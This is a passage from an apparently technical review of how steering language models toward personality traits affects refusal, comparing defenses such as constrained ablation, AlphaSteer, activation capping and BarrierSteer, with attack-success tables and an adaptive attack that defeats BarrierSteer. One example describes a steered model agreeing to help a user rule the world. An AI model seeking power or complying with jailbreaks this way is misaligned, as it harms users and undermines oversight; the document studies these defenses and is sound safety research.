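| Original vector | +18.35 | +1.68 | −1.80 |
| Both limits | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| No false-refusal limit | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.20 |
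| No trait limit | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.80 |
| Neither limit | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.43 |

Without either limit, the search found a vector that makes the model refuse about half the harmless requests, but attack success was only 2.3 points lower than with both limits. The trait score fell partly because the model refused to answer most questions about the trait.

In the row without a trait limit, false refusals rose by 9.8 points even though the false-refusal limit was still set at zero. That limit applies only to the first four tokens, on the training requests, at half the coefficient used in the test, so even a search that met it exactly would not guarantee a bound on the false-refusal rate in use. A developer therefore still has to measure false refusals for each new vector.

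### Is the safety cost separable?

Li and Kasneci conclude that most of the loss of safety comes from a removable component of the vector that contributes little to the trait. In practical terms, this means that some nearby vector keeps most of the trait and does much less harm, which is well supported for the vectors they tested. The 93% result on Qwen2.5-14B is especially good evidence because it was obtained under the strictest limit, which allowed little change to the trait.

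It's harder to show that the vector has one identifiable harmful part. A successful search over half of all directions doesn't show this, because several quite different vectors might have done equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains why. If J is the matrix that approximates how small changes at the steered layer affect the output, and Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which is the real one.

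Their experiments support the argument only modestly. Adding a random direction of length 1 to trait vectors for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B made a negligible difference, as one would expect if the trait vectors were much longer. They also compared trait vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects, which would also happen if both vectors did very little. For constrained ablation, a more direct check would be to repeat the search from several random starts and see whether it finds the same r̂.

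The directions learned for the three traits show some sign of a common structure. Their cosines with each other were between 0.24 and 0.84, far above chance. Corrigibility and self-awareness were the most alike, and power-seeking usually differed most from the others. If one direction caused the harm in every trait vector, a developer could learn it once and remove it from all of them. Li and Kasneci tried this by averaging the three directions and removing the average from a sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-7B. The original vector raised attack success by 10.6 points and the repaired one raised it by 4.7, so removing the shared direction eliminated a little over half of the increase. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. Each vector therefore needs its own search, which takes about 90 minutes on a single data-centre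 graphics card for the smaller models.

#### Further traits

Sycophancy was one of three additional vectors that Li and Kasneci tested on Qwen2.5-7B. The second makes the model favour short-term rewards, and the third makes its answers shorter:

| Vector | Attack success, original → repaired | Trait change, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +10.6 → −5.5 | +0.05 → +0.23 |
| Short-term reward | +4.2 → −12.0 | +1.10 → +1.44 |
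| Short answers (negative is shorter) | +8.0 → −12.3 | −10.69 → −10.91 |

The vector for short answers is a useful case because brevity has no obvious connection with harm, and the repair preserved all of the brevity. The sycophancy result is less useful because the original vector moved sycophancy by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 10. There was hardly any trait to preserve, so the result is not evidence that sycophancy can be separated from safety.

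A trait closer to refusal would be a harder test. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* describes an attempt to undo the effect of a compliant persona by adding the refusal direction back at two later layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, this returned the refusal rate to 70%, about the unsteered level. On Llama, it raised refusals from 1.6% to 65.5%, but Llama Guard classified 53.7% of the answers as unsafe, more than with the persona alone. Constrained ablation might do better because it can alter the persona vector itself, but Li and Kasneci did not include a trait of this kind or any of the Big Five.

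### A model that refuses and still seeks power

The main vectors come from multiple-choice datasets, and their names can mislead. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes the target answers in each dataset. The "corrigible" answers accept a change to a more helpful, honest and harmless goal. The "self-aware" answers express awareness of being a very powerful text-only model, which is closer to confidence than to self-awareness. The "power-seeking" answers express a wish for more power and influence, as the name suggests.

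Constrained ablation treats all three as traits to preserve. On Llama, the average probability of the power-seeking answer was 32% without steering, 72% with the original vector and 71% with the repaired one. In one written example, a user offers to help Qwen2.5-7B rule the world so they can spread welfare and advance science together. With the repaired vector, the model calls the vision inspiring and starts drafting economic policies. The judge scored this answer 8 out of 10 for power-seeking, the same as the answer with the original vector. The unsteered model's answer scored 6.

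This is a success by the method's own standards. Refusal can diverge from a model's wider values in this way because it seems to depend on little information. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that, in the one model its researchers tested by intervention, the decision to refuse depends on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, not on the broader representations the model uses to judge right and wrong. Repairing the response to that signal therefore does not ensure that the model behaves well in other respects.

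The same method could cover some of that conduct. A developer who steers towards warmth could add a limit on flattery or power-seeking, with its own prompts and loss and a third multiplier. Li and Kasneci's experiments don't show how well the search would work with more limits, and the method would cover only the behaviours the developer thought to include.

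## Keeping activations in a safe region while the model runs

Refusal repair, OPIUM and constrained ablation all correct a trait vector in advance and then add the same vector on every request. A run-time method instead examines each activation as the model computes it and changes it accordingly. This supports a stronger claim, because a program that checks every activation can enforce a rule even on requests nobody has tested. But enforcing a rule on activations doesn't guarantee that the text the user sees is safe. BarrierSteer, which has the strongest theorem of the methods below, still let through an average of 53% of attacks tailored to it on one model.

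Researchers built these methods for other purposes, such as adding refusals or keeping a model in its default persona. None of their papers reports a test with a personality vector, so using the methods to protect a model with a steered personality is only a proposal.

### Reaching a target with the least disturbance

The most modest claim is that steering will disturb the rest of the activation as little as possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into an optimisation problem. They scale the activation h and the target direction d to length 1 and choose the cosine a that the steered activation x should have with d. Their method, COAST, then looks for the x that solves

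minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = a

and restores the original length afterwards.

If another feature has direction f, steering the activation from h to x changes its dot product with f by f·(x − h). The "collateral damage" being minimised is the average square of this change over all other features, which gives the formula with Σ as the average of ffᵀ. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the researchers use the average of hhᵀ over a sample of text for Σ. This penalises changes more heavily along directions that the model uses heavily.

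The length of h is fixed, so increasing its component along d shrinks its other components, and Σ determines which ones. If Σ treats all directions alike, the solution is to rotate h towards d until the cosine reaches a. For example, if h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d = (1, 0, 0) and a = 0.6, rotation gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If the third coordinate supports refusal, that support has fallen from 0.8 to 0.64. With a very large weight on that coordinate in Σ, the best solution approaches (0.6, 0, 0.8), which preserves the third coordinate and reduces the second to 0.

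Nguyen and colleagues allow custom weights like this but did not test them on refusal. A developer could put a high weight on known refusal directions, but would again have to find all the directions that matter.

For a general Σ, COAST starts from the rotated activation and moves downhill in small steps, keeping the length and cosine fixed. Even with infinitely small steps, this does not always reach the best permitted activation, although a theorem in the paper states that it does. One counterexample has d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0), a = 0.8 and a Σ with rows (4, 1.5, 0), (1.5, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The search starts at (0.8, 0.6, 0), where the damage is 1.76, and stays there because every small step increases the damage. But the damage at (0.8, −0.6, 0) is 1.28. A slower method in the paper, which lists all the candidate solutions, would find this better point.

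The researchers tested COAST by steering four models towards complying with harmful requests, so a high attack success rate meant that the steering had worked. The experiments therefore don't test whether COAST preserves safety. The researchers measured side effects as lost accuracy on six small benchmarks. At the same attack success rate, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered with ordinary vector addition. COAST slowed the models by at most 4%.

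Most of this benefit seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, because simple rotation did almost as well as COAST. Averaged over steering strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, rotation had 51.7% attack success and 66.0% accuracy, while COAST had 52.1% and 65.7%. COAST's largest gain in attack success on any model was about 2 points.

### A correction that nearly vanishes on harmless requests

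Adding a refusal vector to every request makes a model safer but much less useful. AlphaSteer, which Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, designed to avoid this, computes a different correction for each activation:

h' = h + sΔh

Here, s sets the strength and Δ is a learned matrix. For harmful requests, Δh should be close to a refusal vector r, and for harmless ones it should be close to zero.

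The second requirement is the null-space constraint. The program records activations at the last token of many harmless prompts and finds the directions in which they have almost no component. It builds a projection P that keeps only those directions and requires Δ to have the form MP. For a harmless activation h, Δh is then close to zero whatever M is. The program fits M by regularised least squares so that MPh is close to r when h comes from a harmful request.

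Suppose the harmless activations all lie along the first coordinate, such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), and a typical harmful one is (1, 2). P keeps only the second coordinate, and M sends (0, 2) to the refusal vector r. With s = 1, steering adds all of r to the harmful activation and nothing to (3, 0). It adds a twentieth of r to a new harmless activation at (3, 0.1). It adds only a tenth of r to a disguised harmful request at (4, 0.2), which may not be enough to make the model refuse.

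The cancellation would be exact on the sampled harmless activations if they had no component in the directions that P keeps. But when there are many more samples than dimensions, which is the case Sheng and colleagues designed their computation for, there is usually no direction in which every sample has a zero component. AlphaSteer therefore treats a chosen share of the smallest components as zero, so its effect on harmless requests has to be measured and can't be derived from the algebra alone.

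The measurements are good. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that the model resisted, averaged over seven published attacks, and then its average score on four tests of usefulness:

| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every request | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% / 67.1% | 100% / 29.1% | 91.9% / 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% / 77.6% | 100% / 19.7% | 97.3% / 75.9% |
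| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% / 63.8% | 99.4% / 2.4% | 98.2% / 62.4% |

Compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Conditional activation steering, which adds a refusal vector only when a request resembles known harmful ones, scored zero on both mathematics tests, apparently because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests. AlphaSteer's correction is gradual, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold for when to steer.

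AlphaSteer was built to add refusal, not personality, and adding a trait vector could interfere with it. If the program adds αv before applying Δ at the same layer, the correction is proportional to

Δ(h + αv) = Δh + αΔv

The second term is the same for every request. It could push harmless answers towards refusal or weaken the correction on harmful ones. A developer could calculate Δv before running the model, or include activations from the steered model when building P.

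The same mathematics could also restrict a trait to harmless requests, by fitting Δ to map harmful activations to nearly zero and harmless ones to v. This has the same aim as OPIUM, but the correction would depend on the request. It would be vulnerable to attacks, because a harmful request that resembles a harmless one would receive the trait vector.

### A floor under the default persona

Activation capping enforces its rule exactly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the mean for the fully role-played characters from the mean for the model's default behaviour. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual assistant persona.

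Capping sets a minimum τ for the component along this axis. With v as the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 3 and the component is 2, the program adds v once, which raises the component to 3. If the component is 4, the program adds nothing. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded components, which is close to the average for the default assistant. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, because capping a single layer had too little effect. On 1,100 combinations of harmful questions and prompts that assign the model a persona, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose these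 settings after comparing many thresholds and layer ranges, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

They also replayed some long simulated conversations in which the models had drifted from the assistant persona. In one, Llama-3.3-70B encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind. With capping, it acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

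The floor keeps the component along one direction at or above τ at the capped layers, but this doesn't guarantee safety, since about 40% of the harmful answers remained. Lu and colleagues found that distance from the assistant persona is only moderately related to harm, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers.

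This is a serious limitation for trait steering. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with traits instead of characters, being conscientious, methodical and calm fell at the assistant end of the main direction. If Llama-3.1-8B has a similar axis, steering it towards conscientiousness would keep it above the floor, yet *Persona Non Grata* found that this was one of the most dangerous things to do to that model. Traits such as flippancy lie at the other end, so capping might partly undo steering towards them even when they are harmless.

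The threshold also depends on the conditions in which researchers measure it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English extractions. The model's default state was above the English threshold only in English, so capping at that threshold would alter even its normal behaviour in the other 30 languages, generally most in those with little text online.

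Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in those languages, so the effect on its answers is unknown. Strong steering towards the assistant did work across nine languages, reducing the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9% under an attack that assigns the model a harmful persona. Each language's own axis worked about as well as the English one. The direction therefore seems to carry over to other languages better than the threshold does. A trait vector also shifts a model's default state, so a developer would have to measure τ again with the vector in place.

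### A learned safe region

BarrierSteer replaces the single direction with a boundary learned from examples of safe and unsafe answers. Tran and colleagues developed it from an earlier method, SaP, which surrounds the safe region with flat boundaries. When an activation falls outside the region, SaP searches for a nearby point inside. BarrierSteer allows curved boundaries and replaces the search with a formula. In their tests on Qwen2-1.5B, the search took 191 milliseconds per corrected token and the formula took 2.4 milliseconds.

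The formula comes from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots and other moving systems within safe limits. A barrier function b is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot, b might be the distance to a wall, but nobody knows the right function for a language model, so it has to be learned.

Tran and colleagues collected answers to 320 harmful requests under nine published attacks. A classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and each token received its answer's label, which gave about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. They trained four small neural networks on these activations, taken from layer 20. A safe activation should make all four outputs positive, and an unsafe one should make at least one negative.

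#### One correction

With a single barrier, the program does the following at each token:

1. Read the activation h_t at layer 20. If b(h_t) ≥ 0, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, compute the change since the previous token, u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}.
3. Find the change u closest to u₀ that satisfies ∇b(h_t)·u + αb(h_t) ≥ 0.
4. Replace h_t with h_{t−1} + u.

Here ∇b(h_t) is the gradient of b, the direction in which b rises fastest, and α, which is not the steering coefficient, sets the strength of the correction. When the activation is outside the region, the condition requires b to rise, and to rise faster the further outside the activation is.

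Suppose b(h) = h₂, so the safe region is the upper half of the plane, and let α = 1. The activation moves from (1, −0.1) to (1.2, −0.5), so u₀ = (0.2, −0.4). The gradient is (0, 1) and b(h_t) = −0.5, so the condition becomes

u₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0

The closest permitted change is (0.2, 0.5), which takes the activation from (1, −0.1) to (1.2, 0.4), inside the safe region. The first coordinate is the same as it would have been without the correction, so a trait that depended only on that coordinate would be unaffected.

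With α = 0.1, the condition only requires u₂ ≥ 0.05, so the activation ends at (1.2, −0.05), still outside the safe region. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not reach it. If the previous activation had been inside, at (1, 0.1), the same correction would have kept it inside, at (1.2, 0.15). With a flat boundary, this is true for any positive α. With a curved boundary, a large step can still end outside.

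#### What the theorem proves

With several barriers, BarrierSteer combines them into one smooth function:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κb_k(h))

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so B(h) ≥ 0 ensures that every barrier is satisfied. A smaller constant κ makes this condition stricter. For example, if two barriers have values of 0.5 and 0.1, B is 0.1 when κ = 100 but −0.41 when κ = 1, which counts as a violation even though both barriers are satisfied.

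The theorem guarantees that if an activation starts inside the region where B ≥ 0, the corrected motion keeps it inside. If it starts outside, the size of the violation is multiplied by at most e^(−α) with each token. When α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per token, so halving a violation could take about 69 tokens. When α = 0.1, it could take about seven.

The result depends on these assumptions:

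- The barriers and their combination are smooth. This is true by design, because Tran and colleagues built them from smooth functions.
- The gradient isn't zero outside the safe region. Where it is zero, no change u can satisfy the condition. This is part of the usual definition of a control barrier function, but a trained network need not obey it everywhere.
- Near the current activation, small differences in the activation cause only proportionately small differences in how it moves, and h_t − h_{t−1} describes that motion well over one step.
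- The learned region matches the kind of safety the developer wants. The theorem's conclusion about B doesn't need this, but any conclusion about harmful text does.

The third assumption is questionable for a language model. A robot moves continuously from one position to the next, but a model computes the activation for each token from all the text so far. Neighbouring tokens, such as a comma and a technical term, can have very different activations. Tran and colleagues use the difference between neighbouring activations only to choose a local correction, and they check again at the next token. This is a reasonable engineering approximation, but it means the theorem describes the real system less accurately.

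#### Why an activation inside the region can still lead to unsafe text

The fourth assumption matters most. The networks learned from a finite set of answers labeled by an automated classifier. Every token in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including harmless words at the start. The boundary may be in the wrong place for a kind of harm missing from the training data.

Even a boundary that perfectly separated all the training examples would apply only at layer 20. Later layers can still turn the corrected activation into unsafe text, and Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee about text. An attacker can succeed with any activation inside the region that leads to a harmful answer.

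#### Attack success and usefulness

The main tests used 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data, under the same nine attacks. The researchers also used an adaptive attack, which was not part of training and searches for prompts that work while BarrierSteer is running. Each cell gives the result for the original model and then with BarrierSteer:

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
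|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, nine attacks | 19.5% → 0.0% | 51.2% → 0.8% | 6.1% → 1.3% | 23.9% → 0.7% |
| Attack success, adaptive attack | 70.0% → 53.0% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 62.0% → 24.8% |
| False refusals on XSTest | 28.0% → 32.0% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 27.6% → 29.4% |
| MMLU | 71.9% → 71.9% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 55.7% → 55.7% |
| GSM8K | 74.2% → 73.7% | 64.2% → 62.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

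BarrierSteer reduced the success rate of the nine familiar attacks to nearly zero, with little loss on most of the other measures. SaP left attack success between 5% and 24% on the same test. But the same classifier labelled the training answers and judged the final ones, so the networks may partly have learned that classifier's biases.

A defense can stop every familiar attack and still often fail against an adaptive one. With BarrierSteer, none of the nine familiar attacks succeeded on Gemma, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. The success rate also depends on α. Tran and colleagues give α = 0.01 for this comparison, but the results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the ones they list elsewhere for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than without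 BarrierSteer, and 61% of the time on Ministral.

On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased false refusals from 21% to 68% and cut the GSM8K score from 63% to 10%. A small change in α can therefore make a model much worse, and developers have to tune α separately for each model.

Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K score followed a different pattern, falling to about 13% even at α = 0.001. SaP and two simpler steering methods produced almost the same drop. The cause may be something these methods share, such as how the researchers ran the modified model, rather than the size of the correction.

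In two further experiments on Gemma, the researchers used BarrierSteer's learned barrier only to decide when to intervene, and then either added a fixed vector or erased a fixed direction. The nine attacks still succeeded 18.2% and 12.5% of the time, respectively, so the direction and size of each correction must matter as well as its timing.

They also trained separate barriers for 14 kinds of harm on Qwen2-1.5B. The original model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of test requests across all 14 kinds. Using any one barrier lowered that rate to between 3.0% and 6.6%, even though each barrier was trained on only one kind of harm. The barrier for copyright violations, for example, lowered the overall rate to 5.7%. This suggests that each barrier learned something general about harmful requests or refusal.

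Combining all 14 barriers reduced the harmful rate to 0.9% with κ = 0.01, but only to 7.6% with κ = 50. Stronger correction probably explains much of the difference. When 14 barriers have equal values, the combined value is lower than each of them by ln(14)/κ, which is about 264 when κ = 0.01. So once any barrier is violated, the program makes a much larger correction than the violation requires. The false refusal rate at κ = 0.01 would show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

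### A formal trade-off between effect and side effects

A 2024 analysis of fixed steering vectors asks how benefits and side effects grow with the coefficient. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, score behaviour from −1, when every answer is misaligned, to +1, when every answer is aligned. If the unsteered score is B₀ and α is again the steering coefficient, they prove that the steered score is at least

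tanh(mα + arctanh(B₀))

The constant m depends on the model and on how well the vector separates aligned from misaligned answers. Suppose m = 1 and a quarter of the unsteered answers are aligned, so B₀ = −0.5. At a coefficient of 1, the bound is 0.42, so at least 71% of answers are aligned. At a coefficient of 2, the bound is 0.90, so at least 95% are aligned.

A second theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. As the coefficient increases from zero, this bound initially falls with the square of the coefficient, while the bound on behaviour rises roughly in proportion to the coefficient. Halving a small coefficient therefore halves the benefit but cuts the side effects to about a quarter, which favours gentle steering.

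The first theorem assumes that steering shifts the final activation in a direction that correctly separates aligned from misaligned answers to the given request. If it does, a large enough coefficient would defeat any attack, but an attack may succeed by making this assumption false. The second theorem assumes that steering acts like random noise on the most likely answers to unrelated questions. Even then, its bound might not hold. The chance that it does is about 80% if ten tokens account for most of the model's output probability.

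Wolf and colleagues tested both results mainly on Llama 2 13B. Behaviour followed the predicted curve, but the fitted values of m were between 0.5 and 3, higher than the 0.1 to 0.4 estimated separately from the activations. As predicted, accuracy on MMLU was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell on both sides.

If a trait vector consistently reduces refusal, the loss of safety grows in proportion to the coefficient, like the trait itself, so even a small dose does some harm. A small dose would be almost harmless if the vector affected refusal like random noise. Wolf and colleagues saw this proportional loss when they steered the chat version of Llama 2 towards harmful answers. *Persona Non Grata* also reports some damage to Llama-3.1-8B at a coefficient of only 0.25.

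### Combining a barrier with a trait vector

BarrierSteer is the most promising of these methods to combine with a trait vector, because it acts only when an activation looks unsafe and makes the smallest change that meets its condition. But the barrier, as Tran and colleagues trained it, might misclassify a steered model's activations. Suppose again that b(h) = h₂, and that the trait vector is (3, 1) with a coefficient of 1. Steering moves an unsafe activation at (1, −0.5) to (4, 0.5), which the barrier accepts even though the answer may be just as harmful. If the trait vector is instead (3, −1), steering moves a safe activation at (1, 0.5) to (4, −0.5), and BarrierSteer corrects a harmless answer.

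A developer would therefore have to train the barrier on answers from the steered model, at the coefficients they intend to use. They would also have to add the trait vector before the layer where the barrier acts, because adding it later would not change the activations the barrier acts on for the current token.

Constrained ablation could repair the trait vector first, and the barrier could then catch the harmful answers that remain. The two methods may fail on different requests, since one changes the vector in advance and the other responds to each activation. But both learn from the same kind of harmful requests, so they may also fail on some of the same ones. An adaptive attack on the combined system would be the most informative first experiment.

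## Setting the trait during training

A developer can also change a model's personality by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. This stores the trait in the weights, so the developer doesn't have to alter the residual stream with a vector while the model answers. But fine-tuning, like steering, can weaken refusals. The few studies that measured refusal after this kind of training found both increases and decreases, and in one of them refusal changed far more than the trait did.

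### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who devised the standard method for making trait vectors, also proposed using them during fine-tuning when the training data would teach the model an unwanted trait along with what the developer wants it to learn. The developer adds the unwanted trait's vector to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, then stops adding it before anyone uses the model. The researchers compare this to a vaccine.

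A toy example shows why adding the unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Suppose a model's sycophancy is 1 and the training answers have a sycophancy of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own level to 5. If a vector supplies the missing 4, the model already fits the data, so its own level stays at 1, even after the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 6, the total is too high, so training lowers the model's own level to −1, making it less sycophantic than it was at the start.

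In the original experiments, training on data such as wrong answers to math problems made models more malicious, more sycophantic and more likely to make up facts. Preventative steering limited all three changes with little or no loss on MMLU. Subtracting the vectors at run time, after ordinary fine-tuning, also suppressed the traits but lowered MMLU scores.

In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested whether the method interferes with learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B's training cutoff raised the model's accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. They then tested preventative steering and run-time subtraction, each set just strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with run-time subtraction,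 and only preventative steering preserved the model's MMLU score.

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data that doesn't teach any of the unwanted traits. MMLU hardly changed, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The toy example predicts this drop when the vector supplies more of a trait than the data require. The results favour preventative steering for keeping a model capable, but they did not measure refusal.

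### When the vector overshoots

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026) found direct evidence of overshooting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of malicious advice, which gave it an "evil" score of 91.7 out of 100. Adding the evil vector during training lowered the score to 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. The vector reduced the prediction error only at coefficients up to 1, with the best fit at 0.75. At higher coefficients the protection kept improving even though the error rose. The error would not have risen if the vector only filled a gap, because it would then always make the data easier to predict.

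Without the vector, training pushed the model's activations towards the evil direction. With the vector added at a coefficient of 2, training pushed them away, and the model's own activations ended up further from that direction than they had been before fine-tuning. Preventative steering can therefore reduce a trait that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already malicious model on the same kind of data, its score was 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

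To test whether the push itself matters, they edited the training signal directly instead of using the vector. Making it push away from the evil direction gave a score of 0.5 after one pass through the data, compared with 90.0 normally. But deleting that part of the signal during preventative steering weakened but did not eliminate the protection, so the reversed push is only part of the explanation.

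Too strong a vector can also stop the model from learning something else that the developer wants it to learn from the same data. In one experiment, all the malicious answers were also in capital letters, a harmless habit. With no vector, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. A coefficient of 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and coefficients of 3 or more stopped the model from learning either the capitals or the malice. Similarly, a vector strong enough to prevent flattery might also prevent the warmth that the developer wanted.

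The protection also varies by trait. At a coefficient of 2, the hallucination vector reduced hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B only from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi had more success with hallucination, but they used milder data and steered every layer, whereas Grant and colleagues steered one.

Inoculation prompting supplies the unwanted trait by instructing the model to show it during training, then drops the instruction afterwards. It fails when the model refuses the instruction, and related prompts can later bring the trait back. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead put the trait in an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights. They attach it while a second adapter learns from the data, then discard the first. Across nine tests, some versions of this method suppressed unwanted traits more than preventative steering did and kept about as much of the wanted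 ones, but the results were too uncertain to tell how much stronger the suppression was.

### What the safety audit found

Tang and colleagues checked what preventative steering does to refusal. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with the matching vector added at one layer. These are the results on HarmBench without the vector and at the highest coefficient, 3:

| Training data and vector | Model | Attack success without vector | Attack success with vector | Trait score with vector |
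|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

Without the vector, trait scores were between 89 and 100. The hallucination vector therefore did much more to restore refusal than to prevent hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96 on every model. MMLU scores again changed little, varying by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient rose.

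Preventative steering may have lowered attack success mostly by preventing damage from the hallucination data, so the large falls don't show that it makes a model safer than it was originally. That damage was serious. Without steering, attack success was 61% to 91% after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% to 48% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues don't report attack success before fine-tuning, which would show whether the steered models ended up safer than the originals. They also don't report false refusals, which may have risen.

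A possible explanation is that training on the hallucination data teaches a model to answer when it should decline, and that the hallucination vector partly encodes this tendency. If so, adding the vector during training would make the weights change less towards complying, or even push them towards refusing, whereas adding it at run time would weaken refusal. Nobody has tested this, but a good first test would be to repeat the training with a random vector of the same length.

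The measured effect of each trait on safety depended on the benchmark. With the hallucination vector, HarmBench attack success on the two Qwen models fell almost to zero, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts levelled off at roughly 25 to 30% on the smaller model and 37 to 43% on the larger. With the sycophancy vector, Llama became less safe on HarmBench and slightly safer on XSTest, while Qwen2.5-7B did the reverse.

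The rise on Llama is also weak evidence of harm. The HarmBench percentages are consistent with a test of 159 requests, in which case unsafe answers would have risen from 13 to 19. That could easily be chance, especially as each figure comes from a single training run. The drops with the hallucination vector are far too large to be sampling error and appeared on all three models, although Llama's rate rose again after reaching its lowest point, 14.5%, at a coefficient of 2.25.

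### Training a wanted character

While preventative steering keeps traits out of a model, developers usually add a trait by training the model on examples of it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in character, and they trained the small model to favor those answers over its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 texts and conversations in its new character and was trained on them.

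When users told the models to stop playing a role, the trained characters held up well and did best overall. Characters set by a prompt often disappeared, while those set by steering survived better on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B but poorly on Qwen2.5-7B. A judge also found the trained characters' answers more coherent than steered ones in 78 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model, though weaker steering might have narrowed that gap.

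In Maiya and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. They nevertheless report no notable loss of capability except with the malicious character.

They did not measure attack success. In one example, several trained versions of Llama decline to help a user buy steroids, each in its own style. A developer would want this, but one request is little evidence of how often the trained models still refuse.

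Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning for warmth makes models easier to jailbreak. They suspected that a model trained only on pleasant users can learn compliance along with warmth. When they rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, the resulting models were safer. The method required no safety labels or changes to the training objective.

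Better data may not be enough when the character itself is harmful. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made the answers of such characters less harmful and kept them fairly faithful to the character. Ignoring the character was safer still. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, did not improve safety and faithfulness together.

### Training several traits under limits

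In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a limit for each of four traits during preference training: resistance to sycophancy, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity. These traits describe the assistant they want, which is neither servile nor evasive. Improving one trait can damage another, as when a model becomes more candid but less kind.

The dataset has 1,551 scenarios. Each scenario calls for two to four of the traits and comes with one good answer and a set of flawed ones, each failing on a single trait. For a scenario about a friend's bad business plan, one flawed answer might be kind but flattering and another honest but cold. The program can therefore link each comparison between a good and a flawed answer to a specific trait.

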